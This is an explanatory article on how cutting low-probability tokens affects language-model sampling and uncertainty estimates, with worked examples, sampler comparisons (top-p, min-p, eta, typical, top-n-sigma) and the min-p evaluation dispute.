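# Treating low-probability tokens as noise when measuring a language model's uncertainty

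## Tokens, logits and the tail of the vocabulary

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a common word or part of a word. The vocabulary is the set of tokens a model can output. At each step, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

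Researchers also use these probabilities to estimate how uncertain the model is, usually in the hope of catching false statements before anyone relies on them. They treat the model as more uncertain when it spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens than when it puts nearly all of it on one.

At almost every step, a language model gives almost every token a tiny probability. Programs that generate text routinely exclude these tokens because doing so improves the text. Many uncertainty measures also exclude them as noise, but this may not improve the measurement, and working out when it doesn't takes some arithmetic.

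### From hidden state to probabilities

Developers usually build a vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start from single bytes and repeatedly add the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Vocabularies have grown from 32,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 2 to 128,256 in Llama 3, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088, and *Tokka-Bench* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 3 at 262,000. A rule that keeps the 50 most likely tokens therefore drops about 32,000 from Llama 2 and more than 260,000 from Gemma 3. Much of the growth serves languages other than English. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 28,000 of that model's tokens are for this purpose. Most of those tokens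 have almost no chance of coming next in the middle of an English sentence.

*Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model computes each token's logit, its raw score. The body of the network turns all the preceding text into a list of D numbers, called the hidden state. An output matrix holds another list of D numbers for each token. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get that token's logit. High and low logits therefore come from the same operation on the same hidden state. In the largest Llama 3 model, D is 16,384, so each of some 128,000 logits is a sum of 16,384 products.

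The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. With z(v) for the logit of token v, and the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so a gap of 0.69 makes one token twice as likely as the other and a gap of 13.8 makes it a million times as likely. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), which cancels. In an example from *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the logits 20 and 18 yield probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do 30 and 28. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes logits as log-probabilities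 plus a constant that is the same for every token.

This property, shift invariance, extends to training. Models learn mainly by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that adding the same constant to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, and that the gradient in the direction of such a shift is exactly zero. Some developers add a separate penalty on the logarithm of the softmax total, called the z-loss, which does depend on the logits' overall level. Without such a penalty, the loss constrains the differences between logits but not their overall level. A logit is therefore low only relative to the others at the same step, and a logit of 6 can belong to the most likely token at one step and a very unlikely one at the next.

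Temperature, written T, is a number that divides every logit before softmax. Values above 1 shrink the gaps between logits, and values below 1 widen them. This is equivalent to raising each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The most likely token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and all tokens become equally likely as T grows without limit. Aboulalaâ points out that no temperature between these limits reduces a token's probability to zero.

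### Four tokens and 99,996 others

The examples throughout use one invented distribution over a vocabulary of V = 100,000 tokens. Four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. The other 99,996 share the remaining 0.05 equally, at about 0.0000005 each. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can set the first token's logit to 20 and calculate the rest from the probability ratios.

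| Token | Logit | Probability | Top 4 kept, renormalised | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0 | 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.324 |
| Second | 19.3 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.182 |
| Third | 18.6 | 0.12 | 0.126 | 0.099 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 0.08 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
| The other 99,996 together | 6.2 each | 0.05 | 0 | 0.324 |

A truncation rule divides the vocabulary into a head, the tokens it keeps, and a tail, all the others. The tail mass, ε, is the total probability of the tail. Top-K truncation keeps the K highest-scoring tokens. Renormalising divides the kept probabilities by their sum, 1 − ε, so that they add up to 1 again. With K = 4 the sum is 0.95, so renormalising raises each kept probability by about 5% of its value and leaves the ratios among the four unchanged.

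The rule determines which tokens belong to the head and which to the tail. With K = 2, the third and fourth tokens would fall into the tail and ε would be 0.25. With K = 10, six of the other 99,996 tokens would enter the head only because of how they happened to be ordered. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) observes that K alone does not determine how much probability the rule keeps. One token may hold 99% of the probability, while in a uniform distribution the top K tokens hold only K/V, which is 0.004% for four tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

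The last column of the table shows how sensitive the tail is to temperature. At T = 1.2, an ordinary setting for more varied text, the tail as a whole becomes as likely as the leading token. At T = 2 it would hold 97% of the probability, and at T = 0.8 about 0.2%. The example exaggerates this sensitivity because it divides the tail's 0.05 evenly among 99,996 tokens, which makes the tail grow more than any other division would when T rises above 1.

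In real distributions, probability keeps falling through the tail. Wijmans and colleagues sorted tokens by probability, averaged over many positions, and found that the log of the probability falls in a straight line against the log of the rank across the top 100,000 tokens. In the invented distribution, probability drops by a factor of 160,000 after the fourth token. The measured average has no sharp drop anywhere, so where the head stops is largely a matter of choice, although averaging could hide sharp drops at single positions.

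The last quantity to define is entropy, H, the commonest measure of how spread out a distribution is. Each token has a surprisal, minus the natural log of its probability, and entropy is the average surprisal with each token weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes entropy as the expected information content of the next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches ln V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens. In the example, the first token has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and each tail token has one of 14.5 nats. Each tail token has a very small weight, but together they contribute more than a third of the total entropy of about 1.88 nats.

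Papers differ on which tokens they include in the entropy sum. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) defines token entropy over the whole vocabulary. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) also calls its measure Shannon entropy but sums over only the top k tokens. In the example with k = 4, the two definitions give quite different values.

### Three meanings of "noise"

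Ma and colleagues, whose method LogTokU computes uncertainty from the highest logits, argue that a considerable proportion of tokens have extremely low logits and "should be discarded as noise". *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the top K logits for the same reason. Calling the tail of the vocabulary "noise" could mean that it is small, that it is wrong, or that it is uninformative.

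*Small* means that the tail has little mass. Anyone with access to the full distribution can check this by adding up ε, which varies widely. Aboulalaâ takes a few percent as typical. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) reports that during the training of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the 32 tokens kept at each position held 99.998% of the probability on average. That average does not rule out single positions with a heavy tail. *Learning to Couple* (2026) gives the spread across positions for LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions rather than writing from left to right. The tokens outside the top 1,024 held 0.53% of the probability on average, but they held more than 1% at a fifth of positions and 13.2% at the worst position.

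Counting the tokens with negligible probability doesn't show how much probability they hold together. Wijmans and colleagues found that fewer than 0.02% of softmax entries are non-zero at the precision of a common 16-bit number format, which treats anything below about 0.00024 as negligible. All 99,996 tail tokens in the example lie far below that threshold, yet together they hold 5% of the probability. Tiny entries can also matter in training. When Wijmans and colleagues skipped the training signal from blocks of such entries, fine-tuning was unaffected, but pretraining suffered, partly because tokens that were rare in the training text then received no signal at all.

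A small ε does not quite guarantee a small error in entropy, because the surprisals in the tail are large. *EAGer* (2025) calls renormalised top-K entropy "a strong approximation" to the full-vocabulary figure because the most likely tokens contribute most of the entropy. Changing K shows how much the cutoff matters. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) used the top 100 tokens and then the top 5,000. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered uncertainty in all 12 comparisons with either setting, but the reductions were generally larger with 5,000.

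*Wrong* means that the model gives the tail's tokens more probability than they have in human writing. If people continuing the example text chose one of the 99,996 tokens only 1% of the time, four of the tail's five percentage points would be model error. Detecting this error requires a comparison with human text, since measuring ε cannot reveal it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the original argument with GPT-2 in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Text sampled from the full distribution was incoherent, and GPT-2 assigned it a lower probability than it assigned human text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens whose combined probability the model overestimates. GPT-2 is now an old and weak model, but the view persists. Aboulalaâ interprets truncation as a correction for the model's poor fit in the tail, and *Decoding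 as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) still refers to "low-probability noise in the long tail".

*Uninformative* is the strongest of the three claims. It means that the tail's scores carry no information about anything of interest, such as whether the model's answer is correct. To test it, one computes a quantity from the tail's scores and checks whether it helps predict correctness.

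The tail can be informative even when its total probability is small or its probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose a model's tail mass were 0.001 when its answers are right and 0.003 when they are wrong. Both values are small, but the difference would still be a useful warning of errors. Similarly, if a model overestimated the probability of unlikely tokens mostly in contexts where it had little training data, those overestimates would help identify gaps in its knowledge. Whether real models behave in either way needs to be tested, and evidence that the tail is small or inaccurate does not answer that question.

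Text generation relies only on the second claim. By Aboulalaâ's figures, a sampler that draws from the tail 3% of the time will do so about fifteen times in 500 tokens, and each bad draw becomes part of the text that the model continues. Cutting the tail therefore makes sense even if it contains a lot of information, because the sampler doesn't use that information. Measuring uncertainty relies on the other two claims. An entropy computed from the top K tokens approximates the full entropy only if the tail contributes little. A score that treats the top logits as evidence of the model's knowledge, as LogTokU does, assumes that the discarded logits would add no information.

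For that last claim, Ma and colleagues cite *Top-nσ* (2024), a sampling paper by Tang, Liu and colleagues. *Top-nσ* calls the low logits a "noisy region" for two reasons. The first is that their probabilities are "typically negligible" and earlier work treated them as noise, which is the claim of smallness. The second is that these logits follow a bell curve, which often indicates randomness. Only the second reason concerns information. The experiments, however, measure how well models do on four reasoning datasets when they sample only from the high logits, so they are evidence about generation.

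## Why every token gets some probability, and how text generation cuts the tail

In exact arithmetic, softmax cannot output zero, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. A token whose logit is 30 below the highest still gets about a ten-trillionth of the most likely token's probability. Computer rounding can turn a number that small into zero.

Training also pushes the model to give every token some probability. The cross-entropy loss on a token is 6.9 nats if the model gave it a probability of 0.001, 20.7 if one in a billion, and infinite if zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) that a model can keep this loss low in only two ways. It can determine exactly which tokens are impossible in each context, which is very hard for something as complex as language, or it can put a little probability on everything. Developers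 also tend to train large models on each piece of text only once, so every batch is new and may contain a token that nothing in earlier batches made likely.

A model can limit its loss on such surprises by reserving a little probability for them. Reserving 1% multiplies every other probability by 0.99, which adds about 0.01 nats to the loss on ordinary steps. Without a reserve, the loss on a single surprise could be arbitrarily large. If surprises occur once in a thousand steps, a reserve of 0.1% minimizes the average loss. Good training should therefore leave some probability in the tail when a model can't tell which surprises are coming. The tail causes problems when someone generates text by sampling from it.

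### The smoothing account

Before neural networks, developers built this reserve by hand. A 5-gram model estimates the next word by counting how often each word followed the preceding four in its training text. Most five-word sequences never occur in any finite text, so most of the estimates are zero, and a single new sequence in a test text makes the loss infinite. Developers avoided this by smoothing, which mixes the counts with a more even distribution. In a simple version from Hewitt's web post on the paper, also called *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, the smoothed probability is 0.99 times the count-based probability plus 0.01 divided by the vocabulary size.

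Hewitt and colleagues generated text from a 5-gram model with and without such smoothing. The unsmoothed model produced locally coherent prose about a quadcopter's flight controller and its sensors. The smoothed model began a plausible medical sentence and then broke down into strings like "ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". The breakdown starts when the sampler draws a word that never followed the previous four in training. The last four words then form a sequence with no counts, so the next word is drawn from the smoothing distribution alone and is random too. With the web post's recipe, this happens after about a hundred words on average.

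Their proposal is that a neural language model behaves as if someone had smoothed it in this way:

P(v) = λ P\*(v) + (1 − λ) Q(v)

Here P\* is the true distribution of the next token, Q is a smoothing distribution that gives every token roughly 1/V, and λ is a number close to 1 that varies with the context. Truncation then amounts to "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the support of P\*, the set of tokens that could really come next.

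The four-token example fits this account. With λ = 0.95 and a uniform Q, smoothing gives each of the 100,000 tokens a probability of 0.0000005, and the 99,996 tail tokens have no other probability. In this idealised case, truncating to the top four tokens and renormalising recovers the true distribution.

If Q were nearly uniform, probabilities would level off somewhere down the ranking, but the averages Wijmans and colleagues measured keep falling through the top 100,000 tokens. Neural models also give probability to unseen continuations for good reasons. A model trained on text with "house" in some context will give "home" some probability there too, and Hewitt treats this as generalisation, separate from smoothing. A low probability alone is not enough to tell whether smoothing or generalisation produced it.

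The account implies a limit on how probable a false token can be. Suppose λ never falls below 0.8, Hewitt and colleagues' example value, and Q is uniform over 100,000 tokens. Smoothing alone can then give a token a probability of at most 0.000002, so a token with a probability of 0.04 must have a nonzero true probability. Their first principle follows from this limit and says that truncation should keep any token with a high absolute probability.

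The other principle is to cut only tokens that are also improbable relative to the rest of the distribution. The comparison uses exp(−H), the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy, which is about 0.15 for the example's 1.88 nats. Hewitt and colleagues assume that high-entropy distributions contain less smoothing. They reason that after a word like "The", the model spreads its probability widely because it has seen many continuations. They call this assumption "probably the most tenuous" in their account.

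Any cutoff trades the risk of discarding true probability against the risk of keeping false probability. Hewitt and colleagues weight the two errors separately, and their preferred rule is close to the best possible when keeping false probability matters much more. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much true probability a rule discards by its exclusion rate, which is how often tokens in human text fall outside the set the rule would have kept. If people continued the example text with one of the 99,996 tail tokens 1% of the time, keeping only the top four would exclude about five of every 500 tokens that people write. Sampling from the full distribution would instead produce about 25 tail tokens in every 500.

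### What a probability threshold can guarantee

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that does not depend on the shape of the smoothing. The proof assumes that the model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than some amount δ, which is equivalent to giving every token at least exp(−δ) times its true probability.

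If a token's true probability is zero, all the true probability lies on the other tokens, so the model must give them at least exp(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for the impossible token. A sampler that keeps only tokens with probability above this threshold will therefore never draw a token whose true probability is zero.

How useful the guarantee is depends on δ. In the smoothed version of the example, the model gives each real token 0.95 times its true probability, so the safe threshold is 0.05, and a sampler using it keeps all four real tokens. If a model halved the probability of one token, the threshold would have to be 0.5. At a threshold of 0.0009, which is typical for samplers, the guarantee holds only if the model underestimates no token by more than about 0.09%.

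Practical thresholds can be so much lower than the theorem's because misplaced probability is usually spread over many tokens (100,000 in the example). The theorem covers the worst case, in which all of it falls on one token.

Nobody knows δ for a real model, because the true distribution is unknown. Without any assumptions, the paper bounds δ by minus the log of the smallest probability the model outputs. In the example, this bound is 14.5 nats, and the resulting threshold of 0.9999995 would reject every token. The theorem explains how thresholds can work but doesn't show that any particular threshold does. Requiring only nonzero true probability is also a weak standard if, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, "true" refers to the distribution behind text on the internet, where misspellings are common. The guarantee covers only tokens above the threshold, and Finlayson and colleagues note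 that thresholds necessarily discard some tokens that also have nonzero true probability.

To do better, they focus on a source of error they can locate, the softmax bottleneck. The hidden state has only D numbers, far fewer than the V tokens in the vocabulary, so a model cannot set every token's probability independently. Changing the hidden state to raise one token's logit also changes the logits of other tokens. In a table of the model's log-probabilities, with one row per token and one column for each of many contexts, at most D + 1 columns can be linearly independent. If the table of true log-probabilities has more, some error remains however long the model is trained.

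These errors have a known structure. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, the probability-weighted average of the tokens' rows in the output matrix is the same under the model's distribution as under the true one. For any token, a program can search for a distribution that satisfies this condition, stays within the limit set by δ, and gives the token zero probability. If no such distribution exists, the token's true probability must be above zero.

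Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has three tokens and a hidden state of one number. It gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and they assume that no true probability exceeds 1.9 times the model's figure. A plain threshold would then be 0.47 and would keep only the second token. The search finds a permissible distribution in which the first token has zero probability (0, 0.70 and 0.30), but none in which the second or third does. The method therefore keeps the token at 0.17 and rejects the one at 0.33, which no threshold could do.

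Their pilot experiments used GPT-2. An exact search took over a minute, and a cruder version with about 20 constraints took about a second. When they combined the method with η-sampling, one of the threshold rules described below, human judges slightly preferred its text to that of ordinary η-sampling, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another. Those margins are too small to justify such a slow method. But scores improved as they added constraints, which suggests that part of the error in GPT-2's probabilities comes from the bottleneck, and that ranking tokens by probability is an imperfect way to separate real continuations from false ones.

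### How rare draws add up

A tail mass of 0.5% sounds negligible, and for a single token it usually is. Over n tokens, the chance of drawing from the tail at least once is:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.005 and n = 500, the chance of at least one tail draw is 92%, and the expected number of tail draws is 2.5. The 92% assumes the same tail mass at every step. If the mass varied around the same average, the chance would be higher.

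The risk of drawing a token from the tail depends on the length of the output as much as on the tail mass. With ε at 0.0001, a 500-token answer has a 5% chance of containing at least one token from the tail, but a reasoning model's 32,768-token output has a 96% chance. Keeping the risk below 1% over that length would require a tail mass below about 0.0000003 per step.

Many tail draws are harmless, since an unusual word can still be a good one. If only one in ten does damage, the chance of damage in the 500-token text is 22%, down from 92% if every tail draw did damage. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used top-K sampling with K = 10 to write stories, and explains that bad draws do damage because the model "has not seen such mistakes at training time".

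Holtzman and colleagues showed the effect with GPT-2 and a prompt about scientists finding a herd of unicorns in the Andes. When they sampled from the full distribution, the continuation turned the animals into "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros" and drifted into a professor's complaint about television reporters. They concluded that unlikely tokens created contexts from which the model could not return to human-like text.

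Sampling from the full distribution doesn't always produce worse text. Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of stories and had people rate the stories it generated. Those sampled from the full distribution and those sampled with top-p truncation at 0.95 both averaged 4.13, while human-written stories averaged 4.12. Fine-tuning on stories may have left the model with fewer harmful tail tokens, or the ratings may have been too coarse to detect them.

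### Where the rules cut

All truncation samplers draw from a renormalised head, but they differ in how they choose its tokens. In the table, P(v) is the probability of token v, H is the entropy of the full distribution, and the remaining letters are settings the user chooses. The fixed threshold in ε-sampling is written as c because ε already stands for tail mass.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Setting | Result in the four-token example |
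|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | The K most likely | K = 50 | The leading four and 46 arbitrary tail tokens |
| Top-p | The fewest top-ranked tokens with a total of at least p | p = 0.9 | The leading four |
| Top-p | Same | p = 0.99 | The leading four and about 80,000 tail tokens |
| ε-sampling | P(v) > c | c = 0.0009 | The leading four |
| η-sampling | P(v) > min(c, √c × exp(−H)) | c = 0.0009 | The leading four |
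| Min-p | P(v) ≥ b × the highest probability | b = 0.1 | The leading four |
| Min-p | Same | b = 0.2 | The leading three |
| Locally typical | Those with surprisal closest to H, until their total reaches m | m = 0.9 | The leading four |
| Locally typical | Same | m = 0.2 | The second and third |

Top-K is the simplest rule, but it keeps the same number of tokens in every context. Thousands of words can follow "The", but only a few can follow "Barack". A small K therefore discards good options after "The", while a large K admits bad ones after "Barack". Holtzman and colleagues point out that renormalising then raises the probability of those bad tokens. They proposed top-p, also called nucleus sampling, so that the number of tokens could vary with the context, and found that it tends to range from one to about a thousand.

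Top-p can still cut far too much. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a document that began with the word "Donald". The model assigned 0.96 to "Trump", so top-p at 0.95 kept only that token and discarded the remaining 4% of the probability, including continuations such as "Duck" and "Glover". After "My name", the same rule kept only "is" and excluded continuations such as "was". Top-p at 0.95 can discard a token with a probability of almost 0.05, which is 2,500 times the average for a vocabulary of 50,000.

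Min-p does no better in the "Donald" case. At b = 0.05 its threshold is 0.048, so it cuts all the other tokens, whose probabilities total only 0.04. ε-sampling at 0.0009 keeps several names, but it cuts too much after "The", where top-p allows more than ten thousand words and most good options have small probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues designed η-sampling to handle both contexts. With c = 0.0009, it behaves like ε-sampling until the entropy passes about 3.5 nats, then lowers its threshold as entropy rises.

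Which behaviour is better depends on the task. When Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 a prompt listing countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while ε- and η-sampling also allowed other continuations. They suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions.

Locally typical sampling instead keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy of the model's distribution. Meister and colleagues based this rule on their finding that the surprisal of each word in human text tends to be near the entropy at that point, and they cite psycholinguistic research indicating that speakers avoid words that carry very much or very little information. The rule can exclude the most likely token for being too predictable, as it does in the example with m = 0.2. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that this happened at 8.8% of steps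 with the same setting.

Both η-sampling and locally typical sampling compute the entropy over the full vocabulary, so the tail affects which tokens they remove. Computing the entropy from only the four leading tokens, after renormalising their probabilities, would lower it from 1.88 to 1.16 nats. Locally typical sampling with m = 0.2 would then keep only the second token.

Differences between truncation rules are often hard to detect in the text they produce. Hewitt and colleagues compared the rules using MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, with a maximum of 1. With the largest GPT-2 model, truncating at all made much more difference than the choice of rule. Sampling from the full distribution scored 0.882, while top-p, typical, ε- and η-sampling all scored between 0.939 and 0.944.

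In longer texts, people did tend to prefer η-sampling. Shown the opening of a document and two possible endings, judges chose the ending from η-sampling in 159 cases and the one from top-p in 118. Removing too many tokens also makes it harder for a model to escape from repetition, because the token that would break the loop may be among those removed. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeating the last three tokens of each five more times. GPT-2 Large continued the repetition in 47% of its completions with top-p, compared with 26% for η-sampling and 23% for ε-sampling.

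### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to make text more varied at high temperatures without losing coherence. The four-token example shows why top-p works poorly there. At a temperature of 1.2, the four leading tokens hold only 0.68 of the probability, so top-p at 0.9 must include about 69,000 tail tokens to reach its total. Min-p uses only the ratio of a token's probability to that of the most likely token. With b = 0.1, it excludes this example's tail at any temperature below 6.

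In experiments with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, min-p did much better than top-p at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. At 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, by 36.1% to 35.2%, and both scores were far above any at 1.5. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, min-p scored 26.3% and top-p 6.5% at a temperature of 2. GPQA questions have four options, so min-p's score is close to what guessing would produce. Min-p kept the output coherent enough to contain an answer, which is useful, but the result shows little about the model's reasoning.

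They also asked people to rate stories and reported a clear preference for min-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the data and disagreed. The original analysis had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation. It had also pooled all conditions into one test, including some that used an unusually severe top-p setting of 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with the other samplers in 12 separate tests. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. At a temperature of 1, the average quality ratings on a ten-point scale were 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 without truncation and 7.67 for top-p at 0.9.

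Their other main objection is about tuning, since a method looks better if researchers try more settings for it and report the best. In one of the original evaluations, where another language model judged the writing, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as sampling without truncation. The published table also gave the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. For a fairer test, Schaeffer and colleagues ran models of nine families and sizes on GSM8K, both with and without instruction training. They tried 31 temperatures and six settings each for top-K, top-p and min-p. When every method had the same number of attempts, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, it did better on two of 12 models.

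Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study with human judges and kept their conclusion in the revised paper. They defend comparing samplers at a fixed temperature by saying that users commonly choose the temperature first, and point to other developers who reproduced the benchmark gains. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that in the second study, too, min-p beat the other samplers only at settings where all of them scored below their best. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures and say that new evidence could change their conclusion.

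The two sides partly address different questions. Min-p is much safer than top-p for a user who insists on a temperature of 2, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting b between 0.05 and 0.1. But the evidence gives no good reason to prefer min-p if the user wants the best text or the most correct answers, whatever temperature produces them. The order of operations also matters. If a program truncates before it applies the temperature, it removes the tail before the distribution flattens, and top-p loses its main disadvantage. The original human study truncated first, while the second applied the temperature first.

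### Newer rules and small differences

*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) proposes another cutoff that adapts to the distribution, this time with no setting to choose. The threshold is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would give the same token. In the four-token example this is 0.333, so the rule keeps only the first token and discards half the probability. At a temperature of 1.2 the threshold drops to 0.153, and the rule also keeps the second token.

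Tan and colleagues describe their threshold as using information from the entire distribution, but very small probabilities add almost nothing to it once they are squared. In the example, the 99,996 tail tokens contribute 0.000000025 to the threshold, although they supply more than a third of the entropy.

On GSM8K with Llama 3 70B, p-less sampling had an average accuracy of 0.932 over temperatures from 0.5 to 2, compared with 0.924 for min-p and 0.870 for top-p. This average favors rules that stay accurate at high temperatures. In story writing with Llama 2 7B, p-less sampling was the best of the established rules at a temperature of 2 and the worst at 1.

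*Min-k Sampling* (2026) cuts the tail at the point near the top of the ranking where the logits fall most steeply. It measures relative changes, so temperature does not move the cutoff. In the example, the logit drops from 18.2 to 6.2 after the fourth token, so the rule would keep only the first four tokens. Real distributions may have no such steep drop. Top-nσ also works on the logits, and temperature does not affect its cutoff either.

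Khanbayov and Kurban offer an explanation for why so many comparisons remain unsettled. Nearly all these rules keep the top tokens from the same ranking and differ in how many they keep, so at any step one rule's set contains the other's. Two samplers can therefore run on shared random draws. The program draws a token from the wider set, and if the token also belongs to the narrower set, both samplers use it. Otherwise the narrower sampler draws again and the two texts separate. The chance of separating at a given step is one minus the narrower set's total probability divided by the wider set's.

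Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95, using a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K. The two texts differed within 256 tokens in 73% of cases, and within 1,024 tokens in 93.5%. Small differences in how two rules treat the tail therefore change almost every long text, but they rarely change how often the answer is right. Among eight pairs of samplers for which they measured accuracy, no gap exceeded 2.4 percentage points. Detecting a one-point difference would take between 8 and 32 samples per question on three of the benchmarks they examined, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems.

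### Why a good cut for sampling can be a bad one for scoring

These results show that the tail contains errors worth keeping out of generated text. The tail could still be useful for measuring uncertainty, and the smoothing account gives a reason to think it is.

Hewitt and colleagues distinguish generating text from scoring it. Someone who ranks texts by probability needs even poor texts to have nonzero probability. If every unexpected token had zero probability, a sentence with one odd word and a page of gibberish would both have infinite loss and could not be ranked against each other.

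They also assume that the amount of smoothing depends on how well the model has estimated the distribution in each context. For example, two contexts might have the same true distribution over four tokens, but with λ at 0.95 in the first and 0.995 in the second, so that the tail holds 5% and 0.5% of the probability. The full entropies are then 1.88 and 1.24 nats. Once a program keeps only the top four tokens and renormalises, the two distributions are identical, each with an entropy of 1.16 nats.

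Cutting the tail does not hurt a sampler, because the same tokens are right in both contexts. But if heavier smoothing reflects poorer estimation, the cut removes evidence from an uncertainty score that the model's estimate is poorer for the first context than for the second. The experiments on sampling evaluated only the generated text, so they could not have detected that loss.

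## Whether low logits are random

An uncertainty score could use the tail if it reflects how poorly a model has estimated a distribution, but not if the tail's logits are random. Papers that call them random usually cite Tang and colleagues, who introduced the top-nσ sampler in a 2024 preprint and published a revised version in 2025. They looked at logits instead of probabilities because softmax maps low logits to probabilities so close to zero that their pattern disappears.

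### A bell curve and a few tokens far above it

Tang and colleagues' main evidence is a histogram of the logits at one step as Llama 3 8B answers a question from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Most of the roughly 128,000 logits form a Gaussian bell curve. The highest logit is about 10 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 128,000 random draws from such a curve would typically be only about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the leading tokens don't fit the curve. They call the bell curve the noisy region and the leading tokens the informative region.

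The preprint suggests three sources for the noise. Errors and inconsistencies in the training data may carry over into the logits. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, may leave some probability on irrelevant tokens. Softmax gives a token zero probability only if its logit is minus infinity, so every irrelevant token ends up with a finite logit. The preprint doesn't test any of these explanations. The last two would explain why irrelevant tokens have nonzero probabilities, but they wouldn't show that those probabilities are random, because a nonzero probability can still depend closely on the context.

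The bell curve improves on one detail of the smoothing account, which assumed that false probability is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. Exponentiating Gaussian logits gives a very uneven distribution. With σ = 1.9, which the preprint uses as a typical value, the most probable 3,700 or so of the 128,000 tokens in the bulk hold half of its probability.

The Gaussian also makes it possible to estimate how much probability the bulk holds altogether. If g is the gap between the top logit and the mean, then at temperature T:

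bulk ÷ top token = V × exp(σ² / 2T²) × exp(−g / T)

The first exponential is needed because the average of exponentiated Gaussian values is higher than the exponential of their average. As an example, suppose V = 128,000, σ = 1.9 and the top logit is 19 (10σ) above the mean.

| Temperature | Gap after scaling | σ after scaling | Bulk's probability relative to the top token's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
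| 1.5 | 12.7 | 1.27 | 90% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 15 times |

At a temperature of 1, the bulk is a minor problem. At a temperature of 2, it would hold 94% of the probability if the only other token were the top one. The change is this abrupt because temperature acts inside an exponential and the gains add up over 128,000 tokens.

### A cutoff measured from the top

Tang and colleagues considered and rejected separating the two regions by keeping every token whose logit is more than a fixed distance, such as 3σ, above the mean. They used top-p at 0.9 as a reference and measured where its boundary fell as Llama 3 8B worked through an AQuA question. The boundary stayed close to 1σ below the highest logit, while its distance above the mean varied a great deal from step to step.

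Top-nσ therefore starts at the top. With M for the highest logit and σ for the standard deviation of all the logits in the vocabulary, it keeps token v if

z(v) ≥ M − nσ

and the default is n = 1. Temperature does not change which tokens pass. Dividing every logit by T also divides M and σ by T, so the condition becomes z(v)/T ≥ M/T − nσ/T, and multiplying through by T gives back the original. Temperature then only redistributes probability among the tokens already kept.

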